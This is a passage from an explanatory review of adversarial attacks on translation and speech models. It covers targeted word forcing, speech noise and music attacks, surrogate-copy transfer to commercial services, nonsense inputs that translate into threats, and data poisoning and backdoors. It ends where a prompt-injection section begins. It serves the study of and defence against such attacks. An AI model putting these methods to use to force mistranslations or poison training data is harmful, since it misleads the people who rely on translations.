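However, greedy decoding and beam search can disagree in DeepSpeech for a reason that doesn't apply to translation models. DeepSpeech scores each character and a blank for every short slice of sound, and decoding then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. Suppose each of two slices has a probability of 0.6 for a blank and 0.4 for "a". The most likely sequence is two blanks, with a probability of 0.36, so greedy decoding outputs nothing. The other three sequences reduce to "a" and have a total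 probability of 0.64, so a beam search that adds them up outputs "a". The speech results show why a margin is useful, but not how often an attack on translation needs one.

### Choosing the right prefix for the loss

A margin increases a word's lead, but the attacker also has to measure that lead after the right prefix. TWGA, the removal attack by Wu and colleagues, finds the prefix by running the victim model's beam search. At each step, it records the logits for the beam it is following and applies a loss that reaches zero only when the unwanted word's logit is below the highest other logit by a margin μ. Wu and colleagues note that the same method works with any decoder that picks tokens from the model's logits.

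This avoids computing the loss after a greedy prefix that the victim never uses, but whole-word edits can still change the prefix. It also doesn't quite match beam search, where a word ranked second can still end up in the translation if its continuation is good. The margin μ makes that less likely.

An attacker who wants a complete sentence can use teacher forcing, as attacks on speech systems have done. If each target word has the highest logit given the target words before it, greedy decoding produces the whole sentence, so the loss correctly describes a successful attack.

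Before the attack succeeds, the loss can be misleading. Take a target of ten words and two altered inputs:

- With input A, the first word has a probability of 0.30 and a rival has 0.60. The other nine target words have 0.95 each.
- With input B, every target word has a probability of 0.80.

Greedy decoding produces the whole target sentence from B but not from A, even though A has the lower log-loss (1.67, against 2.23 for B). With A, it outputs the rival word first, and the nine high probabilities after that no longer apply because they all assume the target's first word. A loss based on logit gaps would rank the two inputs correctly. With no margin, it is 0 for B and ln(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, for A.

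Teacher forcing is less of a problem for an untargeted attacker, who can use the victim's original translation as the prefix. That prefix is correct until the victim writes a different word, and by then the attack has started to work. A targeted attacker is in the opposite position, since the prefix may be wrong until the attack succeeds. (*TransFool* uses a reference translation as the prefix, which the victim might word differently even without an attack.)

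The more expensive option that Ebrahimi and colleagues mention is to include beam search in the loss. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, do this to train better translation models, not to attack them. Ordinary training always gives the model a correct prefix, so the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Their program runs beam search during training and checks at each step whether the correct prefix is still safely among the K best, where K is the width of the beam. In simplified form, the loss at one step is

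max(0, 1 − s(correct prefix) + s(K-th best prefix)),

where s is the model's score for a prefix. At the last step, the correct sentence has to beat the best wrong one instead.

The choice of which prefixes to keep is still discontinuous, but both scores in the formula have gradients, and the backward pass follows both prefixes. If the correct prefix falls behind, the search restarts from it, which lets the program share much of the computation between prefixes. Even so, training can take up to K times as much computation.

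An attacker could use almost the same loss by replacing the correct sentence with the target sentence and changing the source instead of the model. In the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, this loss would stay positive after the target word became the most probable, because the whole target translation would still score lower than a competing one. None of the translation attacks described so far uses such a loss.

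### Sampling

Many general language models can translate the same text differently each time because they sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. This makes a token's small lead in probability much less useful to a targeted attacker.

Suppose an attacker wants a five-word phrase and has raised the probability of each word, given the words before it, to 0.6. Greedy decoding produces the phrase every time. Sampling produces it in about 8% of runs (0.6⁵). To raise that to 90%, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.98 per word. If each word has only one alternative, the gap between their logits has to grow from 0.4 to 3.8.

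Repeated attempts raise the chance that the phrase appears at least once, to about 56% over ten independent runs. This helps the attacker if many people translate the same text, but not if the attacker needs to deceive one reader who translates it once.

Sampling makes it easier for an untargeted attacker to get a different translation. If the original translation contains a five-word phrase with a probability of 0.6 per word, sampling changes that phrase in 92% of runs without any attack. Many of those changes will be harmless paraphrases, so a researcher has to compare the attacked translations with the ordinary variation between runs.

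Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, measured how sampling affects untargeted attacks in chess rather than translation. They trained small language models on records of games to predict moves the way a translation model predicts words. An attacking program then played White, using only legal moves, and tried to make the model reply with an illegal one. The model also failed if it wrongly declared the game over.

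The table shows how often four opponents succeeded against a model trained on 10 million random games. Top-k sampling draws from the four most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

| How the opponent chooses its moves | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own favourite legal move | 17.2% | 31.5% | 40.8% |
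| A random legal move | 67.3% | 70.3% | 80.4% |
| The legal move the model finds least likely | 51.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| The legal move that makes an illegal reply likeliest | 97.2% | 95.8% | 97.8% |

Even the opponent that played the moves the model rated most likely succeeded more often under sampling, so part of the increase doesn't depend on a clever attack. Greedy decoding produces an illegal move only when the model ranks it first, while sampling can produce one whenever it has some probability. If that probability is 1% at each move, the chance of at least one illegal move over 70 moves is about 50%.

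The strongest attack's success rate hardly changed, because it already succeeded almost every time. Against a model trained on human games, its success rate rose from under 40% with greedy decoding to 65% with top-k sampling, even though the attack looks for the single most likely illegal reply, which is the right target only under greedy decoding. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the attack finds positions where the model is generally unreliable, not just single mistakes.

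But any illegal move counted as a success in these tests. Sampling would probably have hindered an attacker who needed one particular illegal move or a particular series of them.

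## How much must the attacker be allowed to change?

An attacker who can change anything could write "arrests" in place of "helps". Forcing a word is difficult only when the change is limited, so a success rate means little unless the limit is given with it. According to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), a well-tuned targeted attack on speech recognition always succeeds if the added noise is unlimited. The paper therefore judges defences by how much noise the attacker needs.

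Forcing a wrong word also spoils the translation, so a targeted attack needs at least the smallest budget that lets an untargeted attack succeed. *TransferBreaker* (2026) notes that a system that keeps its correct output under every change within some budget is therefore also safe from targeted attacks within that budget, although the paper doesn't offer such a system. How much more a targeted attack needs depends partly on what the budget measures.

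### What a budget can limit

Studies of text attacks usually limit the number of edited characters or words. This limit is easy to check but crude, because a single edit can change the meaning slightly, as from "policeman" to "policemen", or greatly, as from "helps" to "stops". Many studies therefore also require the altered sentence to stay close in meaning to the original, as scored by a separate model.

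For sound, the usual limit is the loudness of the noise relative to the speech. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, define this signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖),

where x is the recording and δ is the noise. The result is in decibels. At 20 decibels the noise has a tenth of the amplitude of the speech, and at 40 decibels a hundredth.

Computing time also limits the attacker. When Olivier and Raj attacked the medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, their untargeted attack ran for 200 steps (about 2 minutes per recording) and their targeted attack ran for up to 2,000 steps (about 25 minutes). An attacker who doesn't own the model also has to limit the number of queries, because the service's operator may charge for them or notice them.

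An attack that changes less of a sentence can need many more queries. In the removal tests that Wu and colleagues ran on a transformer, the ranking attack by Wallace and colleagues edited 6.9% of the sentence on average but queried the model about 1,466 times. TWGA edited 12.2%, needed about 30 queries, and succeeded twice as often.

Attackers can also make smaller changes if they can query the model more often. In *LBA* (2026), which attacks text classifiers that reveal only their final answer, the altered texts kept getting closer to the originals as more queries were allowed.

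### How fast the number of candidates grows

If a sentence has 20 words and the vocabulary has 30,000, an attacker who replaces k words can choose the positions in C(20, k) ways and the new words in 29,999ᵏ ways. The last column of the table assumes a stricter rule that allows only ten synonyms for each word.

| Words replaced | Any word in the vocabulary | Ten synonyms per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 200 |
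| 2 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 19,000 |
| 3 | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 million |
| Any number | 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ |

The last row uses a formula from *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). A sentence with W words and T possible replacements for each has (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions. At 1,000 translations per second, an attacker could test every way of replacing one word in ten minutes, but testing every way of replacing two would take more than five years.

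Suppose one altered sentence in a million produces the word the attacker wants. On average, 0.6 single replacements per sentence would then work, so many sentences have no solution at all. With two replacements, about 170,000 combinations would work. Allowing the second edit makes it almost certain that a solution exists, but a random guess is still right only once in a million tries. A targeted attacker therefore needs a large enough edit budget for a solution to exist, and enough queries or good enough gradients to find it.

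The rules for which words may be replaced, and with what, can affect an attack's success far more than the search method does. Yoo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a version of the language model BERT that judges whether restaurant and shop reviews are positive. A greedy search succeeded for 39.5% of reviews under the strictest of three sets of replacement rules and 93.2% under the loosest. A beam search that kept eight texts at a time raised these figures to only 42.7% and 95.6%, while using five to seven times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues complain that new attacks often introduce a new search method and new rules together, so nobody can tell which improved the results.

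### Three ways to spend the edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues make all character edits at once for untargeted attacks and one at a time for removal attacks. For targeted attacks, which they consider the hardest, they use a beam search of width five. Making all the edits at once takes only one forward and one backward pass, but it ignores how the edits affect each other.

The other two methods may change at most 20% of the characters. If r is the number of edits allowed and b is the beam width, the beam search needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. For a text of 100 characters, which allows 20 edits, the beam search needs about 100 of each and the greedy search needs 20.

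In an invented example, edit A lowers the attack loss by 0.5, and the best edit after it lowers the loss by another 0.3. Edit B lowers the loss by only 0.4 but allows a second edit that lowers it by another 2.0. A greedy search picks A and never finds the better pair, but a beam search can find it because it keeps both A and B as candidates.

*BeamAttack* (2023) gives the same reason for using a beam in attacks on text classifiers, and notes that greedy search is a beam search of width one. An untargeted attacker probably loses less by picking A, since another wrong word may turn up anyway. That would fit the small gains Yoo and colleagues found. But Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report a greedy version of their targeted attack, so the benefit of the wider search is unknown.

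Their published examples give some idea of how many edits different targets need. Forcing "ruin", the second most likely word, took two character edits, and forcing "psychopath" took three. Forcing "throwaway", the 100th most likely word, took about 14 of the 16 edits allowed for that 81-character sentence.

A very small change to the input can still have a large effect if the attacker's target is an output the model is already likely to produce. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) adds a single word that makes a translation system leave out a whole sentence. One word may be enough because the target output is close to the translation the system already gives for the rest of the text.

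### Does an unlikely word need a bigger budget?

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that attacks aiming for the 100th most likely word succeeded less than a tenth as often as those aiming for the second most likely. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found the opposite for English–French, where success rose from 76.13% to 85.50%, but the two studies used different rules for almost everything.

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Sadrizadeh and colleagues |
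|---|---|---|
| Allowed edits | Up to 20% of characters | Any token, with a penalty for lost similarity |
| After a failure | No further attempt reported | Up to two more attempts with a weaker penalty |
| Place of the new word | Where the old word was | Wherever it is easiest |
| Success | New word appears and the rest stays similar | New word appears |
| Victim | Character-level recurrent models | Marian transformers |

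The attacker in the first study must also use misspellings, while the attacker in the second can use real words, including ones that lead naturally to the target.

The similarity penalty in the second study works like a flexible budget. The program minimises

attack loss + α · (average distance between old and new tokens),

starting with α = 10. If the attack fails, it tries again with α = 4 and then α = 1. Suppose that a new word in a 20-token sentence lies at a distance of 0.8 from the old one. It adds 0.8/20 = 0.04 to the average, so the replacement must lower the attack loss by at least 0.4 to be worthwhile at α = 10, but by only 0.04 at α = 1.

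The simplest explanation for the high success with unlikely words is that the attack made larger changes to the original, since average similarity to it fell from 0.91 to 0.84. In a separate test with the second most likely word, a smaller α raised success and lowered similarity. However, this explanation is an inference, because Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't report how many attacks needed each value of α.

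It also doesn't explain why success rises instead of holding steady. Success may rise because the gradient of the log-loss is larger for an unlikely word, which makes the similarity penalty relatively weaker. But the rise isn't general. For German, the success rates were 78.60%, 75.25% and 80.83% for the 2nd, 10th and 100th words.

Seq2Sick, tested on the same models with the same definition of success, did get worse as the target became less likely. Its success rate fell from 69.26% to 61.87% for French and from 68.66% to 62.58% for German, far less than a factor of ten. The much larger drop in the first study therefore probably comes from its stricter conditions, above all the requirement to put the new word in the old one's place without disturbing the rest. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time.

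Under the looser rule, a word's rank may not be a good guide to how hard it is to force. Sadrizadeh and colleagues succeeded far more often with "guerre" than with the second most likely word, although "guerre" must have been very unlikely in most of the translations. A noun with a plain English equivalent may be easier to force than whatever token ranks second.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested a similar question on a language model, Falcon-7b. It searched for up to ten freely chosen tokens that, when placed in front of a passage, would make the model continue with a given target token. The search succeeded for at least 89% of the 75 most likely targets, but for only 46% of targets drawn at random from the whole ranking. When it succeeded for a random target, the number of added tokens had little to do with the target's likelihood rank.

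The same paper proves a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The fixed text pushes the layer's output, and the attacker has to cancel the part of that push that is at right angles to the desired output. The attacker can cancel at most k · γ, where k is the number of free tokens and γ depends on the layer and the fixed text. If the part to be cancelled is larger than that, no choice of tokens can produce the output. A full model has many layers, so this result doesn't give the number of tokens an attacker would need to control in a real translation system.

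### Forcing a sentence through speech

An attacker can make changes to audio as small as the recording's precision allows. Olivier and Raj tried to make Whisper transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", word for word. They succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases with the English-only versions and 53% to 82% with the multilingual ones. The average signal-to-noise ratio was between 27 and 41 decibels. Whisper generates its output token by token, and the first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss.

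Liu and colleagues went a step further by attacking speech translators. They used five short target sentences, such as "You make me sick", and 12 recordings in six languages, which gives 60 cases. Their loss is

L(δ) = Σ −log p(target token | recording + δ, prefix),

where the sum runs over every token of the target sentence and over every output language that the attacker has chosen.

They call this teacher forcing, which normally means that the prefix comes from the target sentence, but in their formula and algorithm it comes from the model's own output. If that output still begins with "The bus", the loss favors "you", the third word of "Shame on you", as the next word. That continuation is odd, but the first token never has this problem, and once it is right, the second token has the correct prefix too. The attack can therefore correct the output from left to right.

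The program keeps each sample of the noise between −ε and ε and filters the noise to between 1 and 4 kilohertz. The table shows how many of the 60 attacks succeeded on four versions of Meta's Seamless model when English was the output language.

| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless Large | 59 | 52 | 32 |
| Seamless Medium | 60 | 57 | 44 |
| Seamless M4T v2 | 57 | 54 | 25 |
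| Seamless Expressive | 55 | 49 | 36 |

Other output languages gave similar results on Seamless Large, with 52 to 59 successes at the highest limit and 30 to 42 at the lowest.

The noise is probably audible at the higher limits, although Liu and colleagues describe it as imperceptible. If the recordings use the common scale from −1 to 1, ε = 0.5 allows noise at half of full volume. The altered recordings scored 1.1, 1.4 and 2.4 at the three limits on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5. Most listeners could still understand the speech at ε = 0.1, but speech can be understandable even when the noise is audible.

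### Languages the attacker didn't aim for

Noise that forces an English sentence sometimes forces the same meaning in other languages, and does so much more often if the attacker optimises for several languages at once. The attacker never optimised for Italian or Spanish in this test on Seamless Large, again with 60 cases each.

| Languages in the loss | English, ε = 0.1 | Italian, ε = 0.1 | Spanish, ε = 0.1 | English, ε = 0.01 | Italian, ε = 0.01 | Spanish, ε = 0.01 |
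|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 14 | 22 | 32 | 15 | 20 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 34 | 35 | 38 | 17 | 24 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 49 | 51 | 38 | 22 | 33 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 | 37 | 42 |

Liu and colleagues think that Seamless maps speech to a representation of meaning that its languages share, and that targeting several languages steers the noise closer to the intended meaning. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect with images, where noise built to spoil captions in one language also spoiled them in others. But spoiling a caption is easier than carrying one particular sentence into an unseen language.

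The English columns are more surprising, because noise optimized for four languages works more often in English than noise optimized for English alone. The difference is even clearer for Canary, a speech translator from Nvidia. At ε = 0.5, the attack succeeded in 4 of 10 cases with only English in the loss, and in all 10 with four languages. If both tests used the same recordings, noise that worked within this limit also existed for the six failures, but the search missed it, so a larger noise budget wouldn't have helped.

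### Music in place of noise

Liu and colleagues also attacked the translators without using any speech. They noticed that the translators turn pure music into sentences, so they used a music generator to compose pieces that would be translated into sentences they had chosen. The generator starts from random noise and gradually removes it until music remains. The attack adjusts the starting noise and the parts of the generator that handle chords and beat, but leaves the written description of the music unchanged.

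This attack has no loudness limit because there is no original recording to stay close to, so the audio only has to sound like music. With English in the loss, it produced the intended English meaning in 9 of 10 cases on Seamless Large. When the loss included four languages, the attack also worked in 9 of 10 cases for Italian and all 10 for Spanish, which the attacker had not targeted.

The attacker can reuse a finished piece and play it aloud. Liu and colleagues prepared some pieces for this by adding echoes and background speech during the optimisation. They played these pieces through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone or phone. Between 25 and 47 of every 60 attempts succeeded, depending on the model, device and language.

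### Is discrete text the barrier?

The speech attacks are evidence against the idea that a huge output space protects a translator, but they don't show that text is harder to attack because it is discrete. A speech attacker can make smaller changes than a text attacker, but also has far more values to change. At 16,000 samples per second, a three-second recording contains 48,000 adjustable numbers, while the same sentence in writing might have 12 words. A limit on audible noise also isn't comparable to a limit on changed words. Seamless accepts written input too, so a researcher could attack the same decoder through both speech and text, but Liu and colleagues attacked it only through speech.

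*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) makes this kind of comparison on a small language model. The attacks tried to make the model continue a random text with exact, randomly chosen tokens. An attacker who replaced tokens needed about 8 input tokens to control one output token, while an attacker who adjusted embeddings directly could control about 24 output tokens with the embedding of a single input token.

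Much of this difference comes from the amount of information the attacker controls. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, while its embedding in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The embedding attack was less efficient per bit, needing about 22 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with about 8 for the token attack. This suggests that text is hard to attack largely because the attacker controls so few bits per token. However, the altered text didn't have to keep its original meaning, which a translation attack would require. The token search also used no gradients, so a better search might have needed fewer tokens.

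Speech translators can also fail when the change is discrete. In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) took a text attack that changes the grammatical forms of words and adapted it to speech. The adapted attack, which aimed only to make translations worse, badly hurt leading systems. Training on altered text, without any altered speech, recovered more than 3 BLEU points on average.

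In one test, Liu and colleagues made sound more discrete by taking finished attacks with ε = 0.1 and rounding every sample to one of 256 levels. Successes fell from 52 to 12 out of 60. A speech attacker who expected this rounding might avoid the loss by rounding at every step of the attack, as Seq2Sick does with words.

But the rounding mostly didn't repair the translations. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, their average similarity to the attacker's sentence fell from 0.90 to 0.27, but their similarity to the correct translation rose only from 0.03 to 0.14.

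## What can an attacker do without the model's gradients?

An attacker who sees only a commercial service's finished translations can compute gradients on a copy of the model, or search without gradients for inputs that damage the translation in any way. Other attackers plant examples in the model's training data, or write instructions into the text to be translated and hope the model follows them.

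### Training a copy

Wallace and colleagues built their surrogates by sending about 4.5 million English sentences to each of Google, Bing and Systran and training transformers on the German translations.

Researchers first ran tests on their own German–English models, so that they could vary how much the attacker knew. The victim scored 34.6 BLEU on a set of transcribed talks. A copy with the same design, trained on the same German sentences, scored 34.4. Another copy had a different design and was trained on parliamentary speeches instead of talks. It scored 33.8, although it needed three times as much data. The attacker therefore doesn't have to know how the victim works or what its developers trained it on to copy it.

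The copies of the commercial services were nearly as good as the originals. On the news test, the copies scored 31.5 for Google, 32.4 for Bing and 27.6 for Systran, each within 0.6 BLEU of the service itself. On the talks, which are a different kind of text, the gap was at most 0.9. They estimated that the English–German translations would cost $6,000 from Bing or about $12,800 from Google at official prices, but as little as $10 if the attacker collected them from a free website. (None of these figures includes the cost of training.)

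Two equally good systems can translate the same sentence in different words. Wallace and colleagues compared each copy's translations with those of the service it imitated, and found BLEU scores of 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. Two of their German–English models that differed only in their random starting values scored 62.1 against each other. The comparison is rough because the language pairs differ, but a copy seems only a little closer to its original than a second training run would be.

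### How many word flips carried over

The targeted test used 200 news sentences. For each, Wallace and colleagues picked a word in the German translation that has an antonym and tried to make the system output the antonym instead. They barred the search from adding the English for the antonym, or an English synonym of it, to the source, because the antonym would then be a correct translation.

| Service | Success on the copy | Tokens changed | Share that also worked on the service | Overall |
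|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 18% |

The last column multiplies the two success rates. For Google, the attack worked on the copy for 175 of the 200 sentences and on the real service for about 38 of them. In one published example, changing a single token in a plea for help in dangerous heat led Google's German translation to give the temperature as a pleasant 22°C.

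So an attacker with a good copy forced the chosen word in roughly one sentence out of every five to ten. That rate is much lower than on the copies, but not small for someone who has never seen the victim's parameters. An attacker can also prepare several altered versions of a sentence and keep whichever works. If each had an independent 22% chance, at least one of five would work 71% of the time, but versions of the same sentence probably tend to fail together.

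Part of the drop may come from ending the search as soon as the copy outputs the antonym. At that point the antonym may score only slightly higher than the original word, so a small difference between the copy and the service would be enough to reverse their order. A margin like the one in Seq2Sick might have helped more attacks carry over to the service, but Wallace and colleagues didn't try one.

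Google's copy agreed least with its original, yet its flips carried over nearly twice as often as those from Bing's copy. How closely a copy matches its original therefore doesn't explain the differences between the services.

Copying the victim does seem to help. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a transformer trained on ordinary human translations instead of Google's output. Those attacks worked on Google only 8.8% of the time, "about half as often" as attacks built on the copy. The paper doesn't specify which attack this was, but it was probably the one that uses nonsense inputs, for which it reports 17.5%. Half of that is almost exactly 8.8%, while half of the 22.0% for word flips would be 11%. It would therefore be unsafe to compare 8.8% with the 22.0% in the table.

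### Damage without a chosen word

Wallace and colleagues also looked for a single phrase that would spoil the translation of any sentence. They searched for seven tokens to add to the end of each sentence. They averaged the gradients over many sentences so that the phrase wouldn't depend on any one of them.

With the attack phrase added, Systran's translations scored only 5.46 BLEU against its earlier translations of the same sentences. The scoring didn't penalise extra words, so a system that kept its old translation and added something for the phrase would have scored 100. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two trials, so most of the damage came from the choice of phrase.

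This result is much stronger than the word flips. The attacker found one phrase using a copy of the system, and that phrase ruined nearly every translation on the real service without a new search for each sentence. We can't tell from these two results exactly how much easier the untargeted goal is, because they use different measures and Wallace and colleagues tested the phrase only on Systran.

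Another phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase itself and whatever came after it, in 76 of 100 test sentences.

Untargeted attacks can carry over between languages. *TransFool* reports that sentences built against one translation model also damage the output of an unknown model that translates into a different language. An English sentence that misleads one model can mislead another, whatever the output language. An attack that aims for the German word "verhaftet" would not carry over to an English–French model in this way, because that model would have to produce a French word that the attacker never aimed for.

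### Nonsense that translates into a chosen sentence

The attacker can also choose the whole output in advance if the input doesn't have to make sense. Wallace and colleagues start from an English sentence that already has the translation they want, such as a threat. They then replace its tokens one by one, as long as the copy's translation stays the same. The resulting input looks like gibberish with a few recognisable fragments, but its German translation is a fluent threat. In one published example, Google translated such a string into the German for "I will bomb the country".

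This avoids the main difficulty of a targeted attack, because the search starts with the unlikely output and only has to keep it. But the input no longer resembles an innocent sentence. A human reader would see at once that something is wrong with the English, and Wallace and colleagues note that a language model could detect it too.

For each copy, they could alter about 90% of the test sentences in this way, replacing 29% to 37% of the tokens on average. Google's translation stayed the same for 17.5% of the altered sentences, Bing's for 14.5% and Systran's for 11.0%. As shares of all the test sentences, these are 15%, 13% and 10%.

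Those rates are about as low as the rates for word flips, even though the attacker has given up so much. The measure is strict, since the service has to produce a whole sentence rather than one word. The search also keeps replacing tokens until just before the copy's translation would change, so a slightly different model may already translate the input differently. An attacker who replaced fewer tokens would presumably succeed more often, with an input that looked less like nonsense and more like the original threat.

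The test sentences were ordinary news, not threats, so the percentages don't measure how often the services would produce abusive text. Inputs that do produce it could still embarrass a company, or get a message past a filter that checks only the source language.

### Misdirecting the copy

A service can defend itself by making its translations less useful for training a copy. During training, each translation the copy receives is used to compute a gradient, which determines how to adjust the copy's parameters. (An attack instead uses the gradient with respect to the input.) Wallace and colleagues proposed that the service sometimes return a different translation that is nearly as good but whose gradient points in another direction.

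For each sentence, the defended system produces 100 alternative translations and discards those too unlike its usual one. It then returns the remaining alternative whose training gradient makes the largest angle with that of the usual translation. The alternatives can be harmless, such as "other sites in the country" for "other places in the country". The defender doesn't know the attacker's parameters, so it computes the gradients on ten saved versions of its own model and hopes that they are similar to the attacker's gradients.

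They tested this on a local German–English model with nonsense inputs. The "minimum similarity" in the table is the BLEU score an alternative needs against the usual translation.

| Minimum similarity | Agreement between copy and victim (BLEU) | Nonsense inputs that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Even a perfect defence of this kind wouldn't bring the last column to zero. When Wallace and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the same data, with no copying, 11.5% of the attacks carried over. Copying therefore accounts for about 26.5 of the original 38 percentage points. The strongest defence setting removed 11 of those points, about 40%.

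In one setting, the defence lowered the copy's score by 1.8 BLEU points, but it also lowered the victim's by 0.8. The service also has to produce and compare 100 translations for every request. Wallace and colleagues didn't test the defence against word flips. A slightly inaccurate copy might hinder an attacker who needs one exact word more than one who needs any error, but there are no figures for either case.

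### Newer attacks on services they can't see into

Two newer methods need much less information from the victim model than building a full copy of it does, but neither is designed to produce a chosen translation.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, the 2025 attack on Google, Ali and Baidu, trains a small classifier as its surrogate instead of a translator. The attack collects the victim's outputs for a set of texts (50, in the paper's general set-up), turns the texts and outputs into lists of numbers, and sorts them into three clusters of similar meaning. It trains the classifier to predict the cluster from the text alone. To attack a new sentence, it replaces important words with synonyms, choosing those that push the sentence towards the most distant cluster.

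The paper calls this a "targeted" strategy, but the target is a cluster inside the surrogate, not a word or sentence in the translation. A classifier with three labels can't distinguish "hilft" from "verhaftet", so it couldn't guide a search for either.

With five queries per sentence, the attack cut BLEU by 27% on Google's English–French system, by 47% on its English–Chinese system, and by 46% to 64% on the other two services. An older query-based attack called PROTES lowered BLEU more on Baidu's English–Chinese system (68%, compared with 60%), but it needed 46 queries per sentence and changed the meaning of the source more. An attack that only has to lower translation quality evidently needs very little knowledge of the system.

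The second method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and learns from a score. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a small language model to rewrite English to make it harder to translate. They wanted harder test sets because good systems now do well on the old ones.

For each text, the language model writes several versions. Two open translation models translate them into Italian, and another program estimates the quality of each translation. The main part of the score is

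5 × (estimated quality for the original − estimated quality for the rewrite),

cut off at 2 in either direction. A fall in quality from 0.63 to 0.48 is therefore worth 0.75. Smaller rewards encourage correct grammar, a similar length and a similar meaning. Training then makes the versions with better scores more likely than the others in the same group. The method never computes a gradient through the translation models, because it only needs their output.

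On the 2025 competition texts, average quality on an automatic scale fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Asking the same language model for harder text, without the training, left quality at 0.64. On the 2024 texts, which the model hadn't trained on, quality fell from 0.74 to 0.54. Ten German speakers also rated translations into German, a language not used in the training. Their average score fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100. They rated the rewritten English somewhat less natural (60.0, against 67.1), but the drop in translation quality was about twice as large.

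The training also showed that an untargeted attacker doesn't have to care much about the kind of damage. When training went on too long, the model settled on a few phrases that reliably lowered the score and used them everywhere. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used an earlier version, from before the texts became repetitive.

The same training would probably struggle to force a chosen word into the translation. The program learns by comparing the scores of rewrites within a group. When the score measures translation quality, nearly any two rewrites differ at least slightly. If the score instead depended on whether "verhaftet" appeared in the German, every rewrite in most groups would score zero, and the program would have no difference in scores to learn from.

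Targeted versions of these methods are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. The 2020 word flips remain the clearest published case of an attacker changing the source sentence to force chosen words into a commercial text translator's output.

### Planting examples in the training data

An attacker who can't find an input that produces the chosen word may be able to change what the model learns by planting false translations in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers collect much of this data from the web, where anyone can publish a text alongside a false translation. If the developer's program collects the false pairs, training adjusts the model towards the attacker's wording, and the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient.

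*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) reports that 32 false pairs among 200,000 training sentence pairs were enough to make the attacker's chosen mistranslation appear at least 65% of the time. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), false pairs made a German–English system translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". With more than 30 false pairs, the attack always succeeded on sentences the model hadn't seen.

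These rates are far higher than those for word flips on commercial services, and the attacker doesn't need to alter the user's sentence. Someone who writes about iced coffee gets a translation about hot coffee. Poisoning also seems to make targeted attacks easier than untargeted ones, which is the reverse of the usual order. A few dozen false pairs can teach a model one wrong phrase, but they would hardly make its translations worse in general, because the model also learns from hundreds of thousands of good pairs.

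Correct training pairs make poisoning harder if they contain the phrase the attacker wants to corrupt. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* gives the example of an attacker who wants "help refugees" to be translated as "stop refugees". The training data contains many correct translations of this common phrase, and these compete with the false ones. Turning "helps" into "verhaftet" would be hard for the same reason, whereas a rare name would be easier to corrupt.

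The attack needs more false pairs when the training set is larger, though still a small share. With 30 million pairs, it worked when 0.1% of them, or about 30,000, were false. Training a poisoned model further on clean data stopped the attack. This is a fairly simple remedy, but developers need some data they can trust.

Filters may not catch the false sentence pairs, especially in languages that the developers don't read. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) studies models that translate between many languages and share what they learn across them. The attacker plants false sentence pairs for one language pair to cause a mistranslation in another. In one example involving Malay, Indonesian and Javanese, "teh", which means "tea" in Malay and Indonesian, is translated as "coffee". The false pairs passed the automatic tools that developers use to collect matching sentences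 from the web. Pairs with one word replaced were harder to tell from clean pairs than those with a word added.

*Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) describes a targeted attack that poisons text in a single language, with no translation attached. Developers often machine-translate such text to make extra training pairs.

### Instructions hidden in the text

A general language model receives its instructions and the source text together, so it may follow an instruction in the text instead of translating it. An attacker can exploit this with ordinary language, without gradients or a copy of the model, in an attack called prompt injection.

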